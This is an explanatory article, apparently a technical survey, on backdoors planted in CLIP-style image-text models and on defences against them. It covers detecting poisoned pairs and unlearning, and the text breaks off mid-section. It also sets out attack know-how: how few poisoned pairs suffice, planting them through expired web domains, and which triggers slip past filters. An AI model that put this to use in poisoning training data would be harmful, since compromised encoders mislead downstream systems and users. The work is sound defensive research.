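# Unlearning as a defence against backdoors in image-text contrastive models

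## How a backdoor enters an image-text model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. Backdoors are a particular concern for contrastive image-text models, which learn to match images with captions from millions of examples collected from the web. These datasets are too large to check by hand, and an attacker needs to alter only a small fraction of the examples. One defence is unlearning, which changes the trained model to remove the backdoor, and as little else as possible, without retraining it from scratch.

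### CLIP and its loss

OpenAI trained CLIP, the standard example of such a model, on 400 million captioned images from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Many multimodal language models have since used its image encoder (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*), so a compromised encoder can end up inside other systems.

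CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder that turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Training proceeds in batches. A batch of *N* pairs allows *N*² pairings of an image with a caption, of which only *N* are real. Each training step adjusts both encoders so that the real pairings become more similar and the others less. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The loss, which goes by the name InfoNCE, is

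$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

where $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of the *j*-th image and its caption. The fraction in the first sum is the share of weight that image *j* gives to its own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The loss is low when that share is close to one. The second sum repeats the calculation from the caption's side, which is why people call the loss symmetric. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts, and the model learns it along with everything else. At 0.07, its starting value, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than a rival's gets about four times the rival's weight.

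CLIP is trained without a fixed list of classes. In zero-shot classification, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a banana", "a photo of a tench"), embeds the captions, and assigns each picture to the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Because the classifier consists entirely of embedded text, an attacker who can move a picture's embedding toward that of "a photo of a banana" can change the picture's classification.

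### One poisoned pair

Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a street, pastes a small chequered square into one corner, and replaces the caption with "a photo of a banana". (The banana is the target that Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, chose, and later tests borrowed it.)

When this pair turns up in a batch, it is a bad match. Write $p_{jk}$ for the share of weight that image *j* gives to caption *k*. Up to a constant, and leaving aside the rescaling to length one, the first sum in the loss pushes the image embedding in the direction

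$$T_j-\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_{jk}\,T_k$$

which is toward its own caption and away from the captions it currently resembles. For a well-matched pair the two terms nearly cancel. For the street photo they don't, because almost all of its weight sits on captions about streets and traffic, so it gets a hard push toward "banana".

The image encoder can only make that move by changing its weights, and in principle it could do so through any feature of the picture. Changing how it represents streets would raise the loss on the many clean street photos with street captions in the training set. The patch occurs only in poisoned pairs, so the encoder can learn to respond to it without raising that loss. Because the attacker has put the patch on pictures of all sorts of things, it is also the one feature that predicts their captions. Training therefore ties the patch to the caption and leaves the rest of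 the model largely unchanged.

Training could also lower the loss by changing the text encoder so that the caption's embedding moves toward that of the street image, which wouldn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to attack multimodal contrastive models like this, and they avoided the problem by using many different captions that mention the target. Moving the embeddings of all those captions is harder than moving the embedding of a patched image.

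Poisoning changes how the model embeds images that contain the trigger. In a model that Carlini and Terzis had poisoned, two images with the trigger patch had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for two ordinary images. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 images with triggered copies of themselves. The average similarity between the two versions was about 0.8 in a clean model and about 0.2 in a poisoned one, so the picture's real content had little effect on the embedding once the trigger was added. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the backdoor as lying in the geometry of the embedding space and not only at a classifier's decision boundary. However, Carlini and Terzis found that a simple classifier trained on the embeddings sometimes escaped an attack that fooled the zero-shot one, for reasons they left open.

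Most triggers fit one formula, which Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give as $x' = m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$. Here $x$ is the image, $\Delta$ the pattern, and $m$ a mask that fixes how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. Five triggers recur throughout the literature:

- BadNets: a small visible patch, in a fixed corner or at a random spot.
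- Blended: a second image, or a layer of noise, mixed faintly over the whole picture.
- SIG: a periodic pattern, like faint stripes, over the whole picture.
- WaNet: a slight warping of the picture, with no added pattern at all (so the formula doesn't cover it).
- SSBA: an invisible pattern that differs from one image to the next.

Newer attacks such as BadCLIP optimise the trigger pattern against CLIP. An attacker can also leave the captions unchanged and add the trigger only to pictures whose captions already contain "banana". Bansal and colleagues found that this label-consistent version succeeded on 84% of triggered images, compared with more than 99% for the versions with false captions.

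### How few pairs suffice, and how to plant them

Carlini and Terzis trained models from scratch on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset of about three million captioned web images. With 300 poisoned pairs, 0.01% of the data, the backdoor succeeded about half the time. Attacks on supervised classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the data. Making the model misread one particular picture, without a trigger, took fewer poisoned pairs, and an attack with only three worked 40% of the time.

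They also varied the sizes of the patch, model and dataset. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels had no effect, one of 4 × 4 began to work, and one of 16 × 16 (under 1% of the picture's area) worked about as well as anything larger. Bigger models were easier to backdoor. Enlarging the dataset did not reliably dilute the poison. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack hardly weakened as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to three million. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset had passed a million.

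Later attacks needed less poisoned data. Bansal and colleagues reached a 95% success rate with 75 poisoned pairs in three million, while Carlini and Terzis had needed 300 to reach 50%. Part of the gap probably comes from the captions. Bansal and colleagues wrote theirs in the "a photo of a banana" form that zero-shot classification also uses, whereas Carlini and Terzis restricted their backdoor attack to captions already in the dataset. Bansal and colleagues also trained for 64 passes over the data rather than 30, and in much smaller batches, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. Huang and colleagues describe success as almost perfect when 0.01% of the data is poisoned.

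All of this assumes that the attacker can get the pairs into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how. Most large image-text datasets are lists of links with captions, and everyone who wants to train on one downloads the images afresh. Some links lead to expired domains, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Control over 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the most used datasets, would have cost 60 dollars. The researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

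The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not the caption. This is a small handicap, because the buyer can look for links whose captions already mention the target. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and the trained model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The experiment tested only single chosen pictures, so it is an inference that a backdoor could be planted the same way at the same scale. The inference seems safe, because the new owner of a link whose caption mentions a banana could use it to serve a street photo with a patch on it.

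The same researchers searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this and found none. Six of the datasets now publish cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed. This check discards many images, because a hash also rejects a picture that its owner has merely resized. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes.

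After those two studies established the threat, Huang and colleagues found that CC3M contains an unintentional backdoor, and that a popular open-source model from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, has learned it. This is a reason to inspect the data even when nobody suspects an attack. Attack research, meanwhile, has shifted its focus from poisoning fewer pairs to surviving defences. The attack in *BadCLIP++* (2026) poisons 0.3% of the pairs, a large share by 2021 standards, and reaches near-perfect success in tests against nineteen defences.

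### Two scores, and what unlearning means

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary images that a backdoored model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target, excluding images that already belong to the target class. A good attack has a high ASR and barely lowers CA, so that nobody notices it. A good defence brings ASR down to about zero without lowering CA. ASR counts any answer other than the target as a success for the defence, even a wrong one, such as calling the patched street a toaster instead of a banana.

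Unlearning removes the effect of particular data, or a particular behaviour, from a trained model. Exact unlearning means deleting the offending image-text pairs and retraining from scratch. This is rarely practical for CLIP, because it requires knowing every poisoned pair and training takes so much compute. The largest vision transformer trained by Radford and colleagues, the kind of image encoder that most later work uses, took 12 days on 256 GPUs. Approximate unlearning starts from the trained weights and is meant to produce a model close to the one that retraining would give.

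The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the examples to be forgotten, the forget set, and moves the weights the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{forget}},\theta)$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. If the forget set holds patched pictures with banana captions, each step drives the two apart. But nothing in this update protects the rest of what the model has learned, and nothing in it marks the point at which to stop. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes can remove a backdoor from CLIP very well, and that going further often sends clean accuracy down sharply. Much of the research on unlearning backdoors is about picking the right forget set and keeping this step under control.

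### The usual test

Most defences in this field are tested on some version of what began as a side experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They mainly trained their own models from scratch on poisoned CC3M data, but three million pairs produce a weak model, with a clean accuracy of about 19%. To test their defence on a model people would want to use, they fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP on 500,000 CC3M pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) had a BadNets patch and a banana caption. On ImageNet, the model's clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, while the attack success rate rose from zero to 94.6%. The set-up represents an attacker who downloads a good model, poisons it, and uploads it again.

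Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, ran the test with ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer, as the image encoder, and so did Abdelraheem and colleagues a year later. These are their results before any defence, in per cent:

| Trigger | CA, Liu and colleagues | ASR, Liu and colleagues | CA, Abdelraheem and colleagues | ASR, Abdelraheem and colleagues |
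|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 62.6 | 80.9 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
| Blended | 62.6 | 98.0 | 61.4 | 99.7 |
| SIG | 62.8 | 90.9 | – | – |
| SSBA | 62.8 | 66.2 | – | – |
| WaNet | – | – | 61.3 | 93.1 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor, because poisoning lowered it by two points at most. *Unlearning Backdoor Threats* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the first set of experiments, reports 62.7% for the unpoisoned model, and the figure in the second set was 63.3%. The attacks vary in strength. SSBA fails on a third of the triggered images even without a defence, so stopping it is a smaller achievement than stopping Blended.

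Two features of the test affect every result measured with it. The poisoning rate is thirty times the 0.01% used by Carlini and Terzis, so a defender who searches the data has far more to find. The poison also enters during fine-tuning rather than pre-training. The attacker trains a working model for a few more passes at a low learning rate, so the backdoor is a recent and presumably shallow change to the weights. Liu and colleagues argue that a small forget set is enough partly because the poisoned model differs little from a cleanly retrained one. The defender can also compare the poisoned model with the clean original, OpenAI's CLIP. A backdoor learned over dozens of passes in training from scratch might be harder to remove, and good scores on the usual test can't rule that out.

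### What the defender holds

Published results can look contradictory until one asks what each defender had to work with.

Some defenders have the training data. Liu and colleagues assume a defender who operates a training platform and can inspect every pair and every model, but doesn't know whether an attack has taken place. This defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, because they have no trigger to test with. Huang and colleagues similarly assume a defender who controls the training but doesn't know the poisoning rate, the trigger or the target. The hard part for these defenders is finding a few hundred or a few thousand bad pairs among millions.

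Other defenders have the real trigger because somebody has already discovered the attack, and they can stamp it onto fresh images to build a forget set. Abdelraheem and colleagues used 1,500 such images in their version of the usual test. They describe having the trigger as a common assumption in studies of unlearning, but concede that it might not hold in practice.

The remaining defenders have only the finished model and a modest number of clean images. They can search for an input pattern that triggers the backdoor and make the model unlearn it, or fine-tune on clean data in the hope of overwriting any backdoor. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository is in this position and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

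## Finding poisoned pairs in the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned pairs. The methods below measure different things, but each gives every pair a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned pairs that a method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

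Some comparisons also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches every poisoned pair. No real defender could find that threshold, because doing so requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. The rate still shows what fraction of clean pairs would be wrongly flagged if no poisoned pair were missed, which matters because a backdoor needs so few poisoned pairs.

### Captions that don't fit the picture

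A street photo with the caption "a photo of a banana" is suspicious because the caption doesn't match the image. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) filtered out such mismatched pairs, a method later called CLIPScore filtering. They embedded each image and caption with a pre-trained CLIP model and dropped every pair whose cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was above a threshold.

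The researchers tested the filter on their own triggerless attack, which pairs captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes so that someone who searches for sheep gets aeroplanes. Clean pairs had distances of around 0.75 and poisoned ones around 0.85, so they set the threshold at 0.80. The filter cut the share of sheep queries that returned an aeroplane in the first ten results from 93.6% to 1.6%. For a model trained without the poisoned pairs, the share was 20%. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

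Yang, He and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by labelling a random sample by hand. They had poisoned 0.08% of the pairs, so a sample of a thousand would contain less than one poisoned pair on average. The defender would learn from it where the clean pairs lie, but very little about the poisoned ones. The filter also needs a CLIP model that is free of the backdoor.

Some attacks reduce or avoid the mismatch between image and caption that can reveal a poisoned pair. A label-consistent attack creates no mismatch because its captions are true. BadCLIP optimises its trigger to pull the image's embedding toward the target, which makes the false caption fit better.

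### SafeCLIP: sorting before the model has learned

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) uses the same mismatch without a clean model to measure it. When 0.01% of the data was poisoned, a single pass of ordinary CLIP training made the poisoned pairs look as well matched as the clean ones. The paper's method, SafeCLIP, therefore sorts the pairs when the model has barely begun to connect images with text.

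For the first five passes over the data, SafeCLIP trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. This groups similar images together and similar captions together. One pass with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, then roughly aligns the image groups with the caption groups. In a poisoned pair, a street photo with a trigger patch stays far from its banana caption, because the photo is grouped with other street photos and the caption with other banana captions.

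SafeCLIP then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the cosine similarities of all the pairs. The model describes the similarities as a blend of two bell curves and estimates the probability that each pair belongs to the curve with the higher similarities. SafeCLIP labels a pair "safe" if that probability is above 0.9 and "risky" otherwise. In a test on a million pairs from CC3M, 0.05% of them poisoned, 11.4% of the pairs were labelled safe, and the poisoning rate among those was 0.000375%.

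The number of slow passes with the CLIP loss strongly affects how many poisoned pairs end up in the safe set. The researchers found that 12.3% did with no slow pass, 0.09% with one, and 6.8% with two.

From then on, SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss only to the safe pairs. It still trains on the risky images and captions, but separately from each other, and after each pass it adds another 1% of the data to the safe set. In the main tests, with 0.05% to 0.15% of the pairs poisoned, no backdoor succeeded on more than 5% of triggered images.

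"Risky" does not mean poisoned. Nearly nine pairs in ten start out as risky, and almost all of them are clean. That suits a training scheme that needs a trustworthy core and can wait for the rest, but it makes SafeCLIP look poor in any contest to pick out the poisoned pairs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman also report that at a poisoning rate of 0.5% they could not separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up. (A model trained with SafeCLIP on MSCOCO, a much smaller dataset, still resisted a patch attack at that rate.)

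### DAO: images with no close neighbours

Huang and colleagues instead train a model on the suspect data first, then look for traces of the backdoor. Triggered images have very similar embeddings, which form a tight cluster far from all other points. A small random batch that contains one poisoned image will have few or no others. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 members of a batch of 1,024 are all clean is $0.9999^{1023}$, or about 90%. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are then distant clean images and captions.

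Their preferred score is dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), a general-purpose method from data mining:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

Here $q$ is the image under test, $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The fraction compares $d_k$ for the image with $d_k$ for each neighbour $o$, so it is close to 1 for a street photo among street photos and larger for an isolated image. The exponent, the local intrinsic dimensionality, describes how quickly the number of points grows with distance from $o$, and it turns the ratio of distances into something closer to a ratio of densities. Huang and colleagues used $k=16$ and batches of 2,048.

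With a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the image encoder, DAO had an AUROC above 0.98 on every attack tested except the label-consistent one, where it was 0.97. With a vision transformer, the AUROC fell to 0.95 for a patch, 0.85 for Blended and 0.71 for the label-consistent attack. The plain distance to the sixteenth neighbour beat DAO on most of the single-trigger attacks with the transformer, so the method's success does not depend on DAO's refinements. The researchers recommend cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on it.

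The method can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned, because poisoned images then become each other's neighbours. With the default settings, the AUROC for a patch trigger stayed high at poisoning rates up to 5% but fell to 0.65 at 10%. Raising $k$ to 256 restored it.

To test DAO as a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M with the highest scores and retrained from scratch. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Two other attacks still worked on some images after retraining, 9.6% for one that used an image filter as the trigger and 15% for one that mixed three triggers with different targets. The scoring takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the model that supplies the embeddings takes about 100 GPU-hours, and a second model must then be trained on the cleaned data.

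Discarding a tenth of the data did little harm, partly because much of what was removed was useless. Many of the top-scoring images were placeholders for pictures that had gone offline. Another 798 were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which turned out to be CC3M's unintentional backdoor. To confirm this, the researchers started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a pattern that would draw any image toward that caption. The resulting pattern worked on 92% of ImageNet pictures with their own model and 99% with OpenCLIP's. Two similar searches with a great white shark as the target reached 45% and 13%, though these started from random noise, which made the task harder.

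### CASCADE, step by step

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the mismatch signal with similarity between captions, because poisoned captions all name the same target and so resemble each other. Its detector, CASCADE, starts from a clean pre-trained CLIP.

**The consistency score.** Let $x$ be the embedding of an image and $t$ that of its caption. CASCADE borrows a small network from ClipCap, an image-captioning model, to turn $x$ into a text embedding $\hat t$, which is roughly the caption that the picture ought to have. The score is

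$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

For a clean street photo, the real caption fits about as well as the generated one, so $\Delta$ is small. For the patched photo with a banana caption, the generated caption still fits but the banana caption doesn't, so $\Delta$ is large. A high "consistency" score therefore means that the pair is inconsistent. The first term gives each picture its own baseline, which CLIPScore lacks.

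CASCADE fits a mixture of three bell curves to all the values of $\Delta$. It labels a pair benign if the pair has a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the curve with the lowest mean. It labels the hundred pairs with the highest $\Delta$ poisoned and the rest ambiguous. Because the number of poisoned pairs is fixed in advance, CASCADE labels a hundred pairs poisoned at this stage even if nobody has attacked the dataset.

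**The text-based score.** The second stage ignores the images. It takes the captions of the hundred suspicious pairs as a reference set $R$ and scores each ambiguous caption by how little it resembles them:

$$A(t;R)=1-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t'\in R}\cos(t,t')$$

A low score means that the caption looks like the poisoned ones.

**The conformal p-value.** Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that ranks a new score among the scores of known examples. CASCADE scores each of the $q=100$ reference captions against the other 99, which gives $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_q$, and scores the caption under test against all hundred, which gives $\alpha_{q+1}$. Then

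$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le q:\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{q+1}\}}{q+1}$$

CASCADE tests the hypothesis that the pair is poisoned. A caption about traffic that is less like the reference set than any of its 100 members gets $p=1/101$, or about 0.01. A banana caption that fits in better than 60 of the members gets $p=61/101$, or about 0.6. CASCADE clears every pair whose $p$ is at or below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ and flags the others.

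### What the guarantee covers

Suppose that a poisoned pair is exchangeable with the reference pairs, meaning that every ordering of their 101 scores is equally likely. Its rank is then uniformly random, so

$$\Pr(p\le\varepsilon\mid\text{poisoned})\le\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, CASCADE should classify no more than 5% of the poisoned pairs it tests as clean, however the scores are distributed. This guarantee does not limit how many clean pairs CASCADE flags.

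Even taken at face value, a 5% limit on misses is modest. If 2,500 pairs are poisoned, it allows 125 to go undetected, more than the 75 that Bansal and colleagues needed in a much larger dataset. A stricter level helps only a little, because with a hundred reference captions $p$ can't be smaller than 1/101, and the strictest usable setting still allows about 25 misses. The limit also excludes poisoned pairs that the first stage classifies as benign, since they never reach the test.

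The assumption is doubtful because the reference pairs are not a random draw from the poisoned pairs. They are the hundred most mismatched pairs in the dataset, and the ambiguous pairs are by construction less mismatched. Chen and colleagues concede that picking the top scores does not strictly give independent samples. They defend the assumption as an approximation because nearly all the reference pairs were poisoned, between 92% and 98% across eight attacks.

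But an impure reference set is less dangerous than an unrepresentative one. A stray clean caption in the set tends to have a high $\alpha$, which raises the p-values of the captions under test. CASCADE then passes fewer poisoned pairs as clean and flags more clean pairs, so the guarantee is, if anything, safer. If the reference captions were all poisoned but more alike than those of the other poisoned pairs, an ordinary poisoned caption would look like an outsider, and CASCADE would pass it as clean.

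Whether the assumption holds depends on the attack. If the attacker writes captions from a few templates and attaches them to random pictures, the size of the mismatch is only weakly related to the wording, and the assumption is nearly right. In a label-consistent attack, the captions are genuine, varied and well matched to their pictures. Few of those pairs should be among the hundred worst mismatches, so there is no reason to expect the reference set to resemble them. The label-consistent attack is also the one missing from the purity figures.

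The proof also has a smaller flaw. It treats all 101 scores as interchangeable, but CASCADE compares each reference caption with the 99 others and the tested caption with all 100 references. An exact version would compare every caption with the other 100. With this many captions, the difference can hardly matter.

Chen and colleagues also deliberately filled up to 80% of the reference set with clean pairs, and the AUROC stayed above 0.87. This is good evidence that the ranking is robust, but it doesn't test the guarantee, which concerns a particular threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, CASCADE caught between 98.2% and 100% of poisoned pairs across five attacks, which is the closest thing to a direct check of the guarantee. All five attacks use false captions, where the assumption is most plausible. The p-value seems a sensible way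 to choose a threshold against such attacks, but it doesn't certify that a dataset is clean.

### Nine attacks compared

Chen and colleagues compared CASCADE with the earlier detectors on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. Each cell below gives the false positive rate (%) when the detector catches every poisoned pair, followed by the AUROC. Trojan is a patch optimised to excite particular neurons, and mmPoison is the attack by Yang, He and colleagues.

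| Attack | CLIPScore | SafeCLIP | DAO | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 34.11 / 0.9964 | 52.62 / 0.8342 | 2.06 / 0.9527 | 3.54 / 0.9999 |
| Blended | 29.11 / 0.9948 | 74.06 / 0.5701 | 3.33 / 0.8450 | 3.20 / 0.9999 |
| Trojan | 32.69 / 0.9967 | 68.39 / 0.7812 | 5.49 / 0.9676 | 4.05 / 0.9999 |
| SSBA | 55.86 / 0.9953 | 62.33 / 0.5512 | 8.14 / 0.9422 | 3.71 / 0.9999 |
| Label-consistent | 40.26 / 0.7864 | 67.50 / 0.5654 | 18.94 / 0.8274 | 11.51 / 0.9453 |
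| WaNet | 49.01 / 0.9936 | 46.54 / 0.6031 | 7.32 / 0.9559 | 3.63 / 0.9999 |
| mmPoison | 55.14 / 0.9915 | 70.14 / 0.8582 | 11.13 / 0.9710 | 3.77 / 0.9999 |
| BadCLIP | 64.77 / 0.9010 | 66.53 / 0.7186 | 8.68 / 0.9424 | 15.44 / 0.9358 |
| SIG | 51.60 / 0.9965 | 49.23 / 0.8215 | 5.59 / 0.9606 | 3.22 / 0.9999 |
| Average | 45.84 / 0.9614 | 61.93 / 0.7004 | 7.85 / 0.9294 | 5.79 / 0.9867 |

CASCADE has the best average on both measures. It is weakest against the label-consistent attack and BadCLIP, the two attacks that make captions fit their pictures. DAO does better than CASCADE against BadCLIP.

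The margin over DAO is hard to trust, however, because two of the DAO entries contain numbers that contradict each other, so at least one number in each is wrong. If a threshold catches every poisoned pair and flags a share *f* of the clean ones, every poisoned pair outscores at least 1 − *f* of the clean pairs, and the AUROC must be at least 1 − *f*. For BadNets, flagging 2.06% of clean pairs requires an AUROC of at least 0.9794, but the table lists 0.9527. For Blended, flagging 3.33% requires at least 0.9667, but the table lists 0.8450.

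For BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG, the AUROCs in Chen and colleagues' paper match to the last digit those that Huang and colleagues published for a vision transformer at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, although Chen and colleagues describe rerunning every method on a ResNet-50 at 0.5%. On a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues had obtained at least 0.9969 for all four. SafeCLIP's false positive rates for the same attacks also match figures from Huang and colleagues, who measured them while catching 95% of the poisoned pairs rather than all of them. The rates would be even higher if every poisoned pair had to be caught, but 0.5% is the poisoning rate at which SafeCLIP's inventors said its sorting breaks down. The safest reading is that CASCADE and DAO both beat the other two methods at catching every poisoned pair, but it remains open which of the two is better.

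The ranking of detection methods also depends on the metric. CLIPScore has a higher average AUROC than DAO, but it flags almost half of the clean pairs when it has to catch every poisoned pair. Most poisoned pairs have captions that clearly don't match their images, but a few have passable captions, and catching those means flagging many clean pairs too.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIPScore far outperformed DAO's family of detectors. On a patch backdoor, CLIPScore caught 97.4% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 4.6% of the clean ones. The detector of Huang and colleagues caught 4.8% while flagging 5.0%, which is no better than picking pairs at random. The choice of measure can't explain such a low detection rate. The source of the embeddings is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues assume a defender who filters before training and has only public pre-trained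 encoders. A clean encoder places a patched street photo near other street photos, so it still has plenty of neighbours. If Li and colleagues also restricted the local-density detector to these encoders, they removed the signal it depends on.

In their tests too, CLIPScore did badly against subtler attacks, catching 26% of the poisoned pairs of BadCLIP++ and between 1% and 9% for two other recent attacks on image-text models. TraceGuard, their own filter, ranks pairs by six features, such as whether similar-looking pictures have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It flags pairs that rank high on several of these at once. Over 19 attacks, some of them on models that generate text, it caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples and flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. But it missed BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs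 at every poisoning rate they tried below 5%, which is ten times the rate in the test of CASCADE.

A filter can catch most of the poisoned pairs and still fail to stop the attack. Against an attack named ToxicTextCLIP, the filter caught 91% of the poisoned pairs. Removing only those left the attack success rate at 79%, while removing all the poisoned pairs reduced it to 1.6%.

### What the flagged pairs are good for

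Poisoned pairs are so rare that even a detector with a low false positive rate flags mostly clean pairs. If 0.5% of 500,000 pairs, the usual test size, are poisoned, there are 2,500 poisoned pairs and 497,500 clean ones. At CASCADE's average false positive rate of 5.79%, a defender who catches every poisoned pair also flags about 28,800 clean ones, so only 8% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. At CLIPScore's 45.84%, the defender would flag about 228,000 clean pairs.

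This hardly matters to a defender who plans to drop the flagged pairs and train on the rest. Models that Chen and colleagues trained on the pairs CASCADE did not flag averaged 58.2% clean accuracy, compared with 59.7% for training on clean data, and the average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 0.1%.

BadCLIP still succeeded 89% of the time against a model trained only on the pairs that the first stage classified as benign, so that set must have contained poisoned pairs. The second stage of the published algorithm can only add pairs to the set, so it is puzzling that training on the enlarged set cut BadCLIP's success to 0.3%. Perhaps the added clean pairs diluted the poison, although Carlini and Terzis found dilution unreliable.

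The same list would make a poor forget set. Gradient ascent on it would push more than eleven correctly captioned pictures away from their captions for every poisoned one. The damage would also be uneven, because CASCADE flags captions that resemble the poisoned ones. Many of its false positives are probably correct captions about bananas and other fruit, so the model could get worse at recognising bananas as it loses the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that a list of flagged pairs isn't evidence of an attack, since TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of the pairs in one assembled from several sources.

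A forget set can be incomplete, though, as long as it is pure, and purity is much easier to achieve than completeness. Where CASCADE's AUROC is 0.9999, only about 50 of the 497,500 clean pairs rank as more suspicious than the average poisoned pair, and most of the false positives come from setting the threshold low enough to catch the last few poisoned pairs. A threshold that missed about 1% of the poisoned pairs would flag at most 5,000 clean ones. The hundred pairs that CASCADE's first stage selects are purer still, with at most eight clean pairs among them in the attacks Chen and colleagues checked.

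## Unlearning the poisoned pairs once they are found

A defender with a list of suspicious pairs can drop them and train a new model, or keep the old model and make it unlearn them. Dropping them works only if the list is nearly complete, because a few dozen missed pairs can be enough to backdoor the new model. Unlearning can work even if the defender has found only a small part of the poison. The first evidence for this came from image classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes, and the idea failed at first on CLIP.

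### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) began *Anti-Backdoor Learning* by studying how classifiers learn poisoned data. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. Under six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images fell almost to zero within two passes over the data. The loss on clean images fell slowly, because what a cat looks like is much harder to learn than a trigger.

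Low loss alone is still a poor guide to which images are poisoned. After 20 passes many clean images have a low loss too, and of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 26% were poisoned. The method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore changes the early training so that the two groups stay apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\right]$$

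Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set at 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual above the threshold, but below it the sign flips and training raises the loss. The loss on clean images settles around 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls too fast to be kept there. With this change, every image in the 1% with the lowest loss was poisoned, at least for the BadNets patch.

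ABL isolates that 1% after 20 passes, trains normally for another 60 to recover accuracy, and spends the last 20 on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{late}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_c}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{D_b}[\ell]$$

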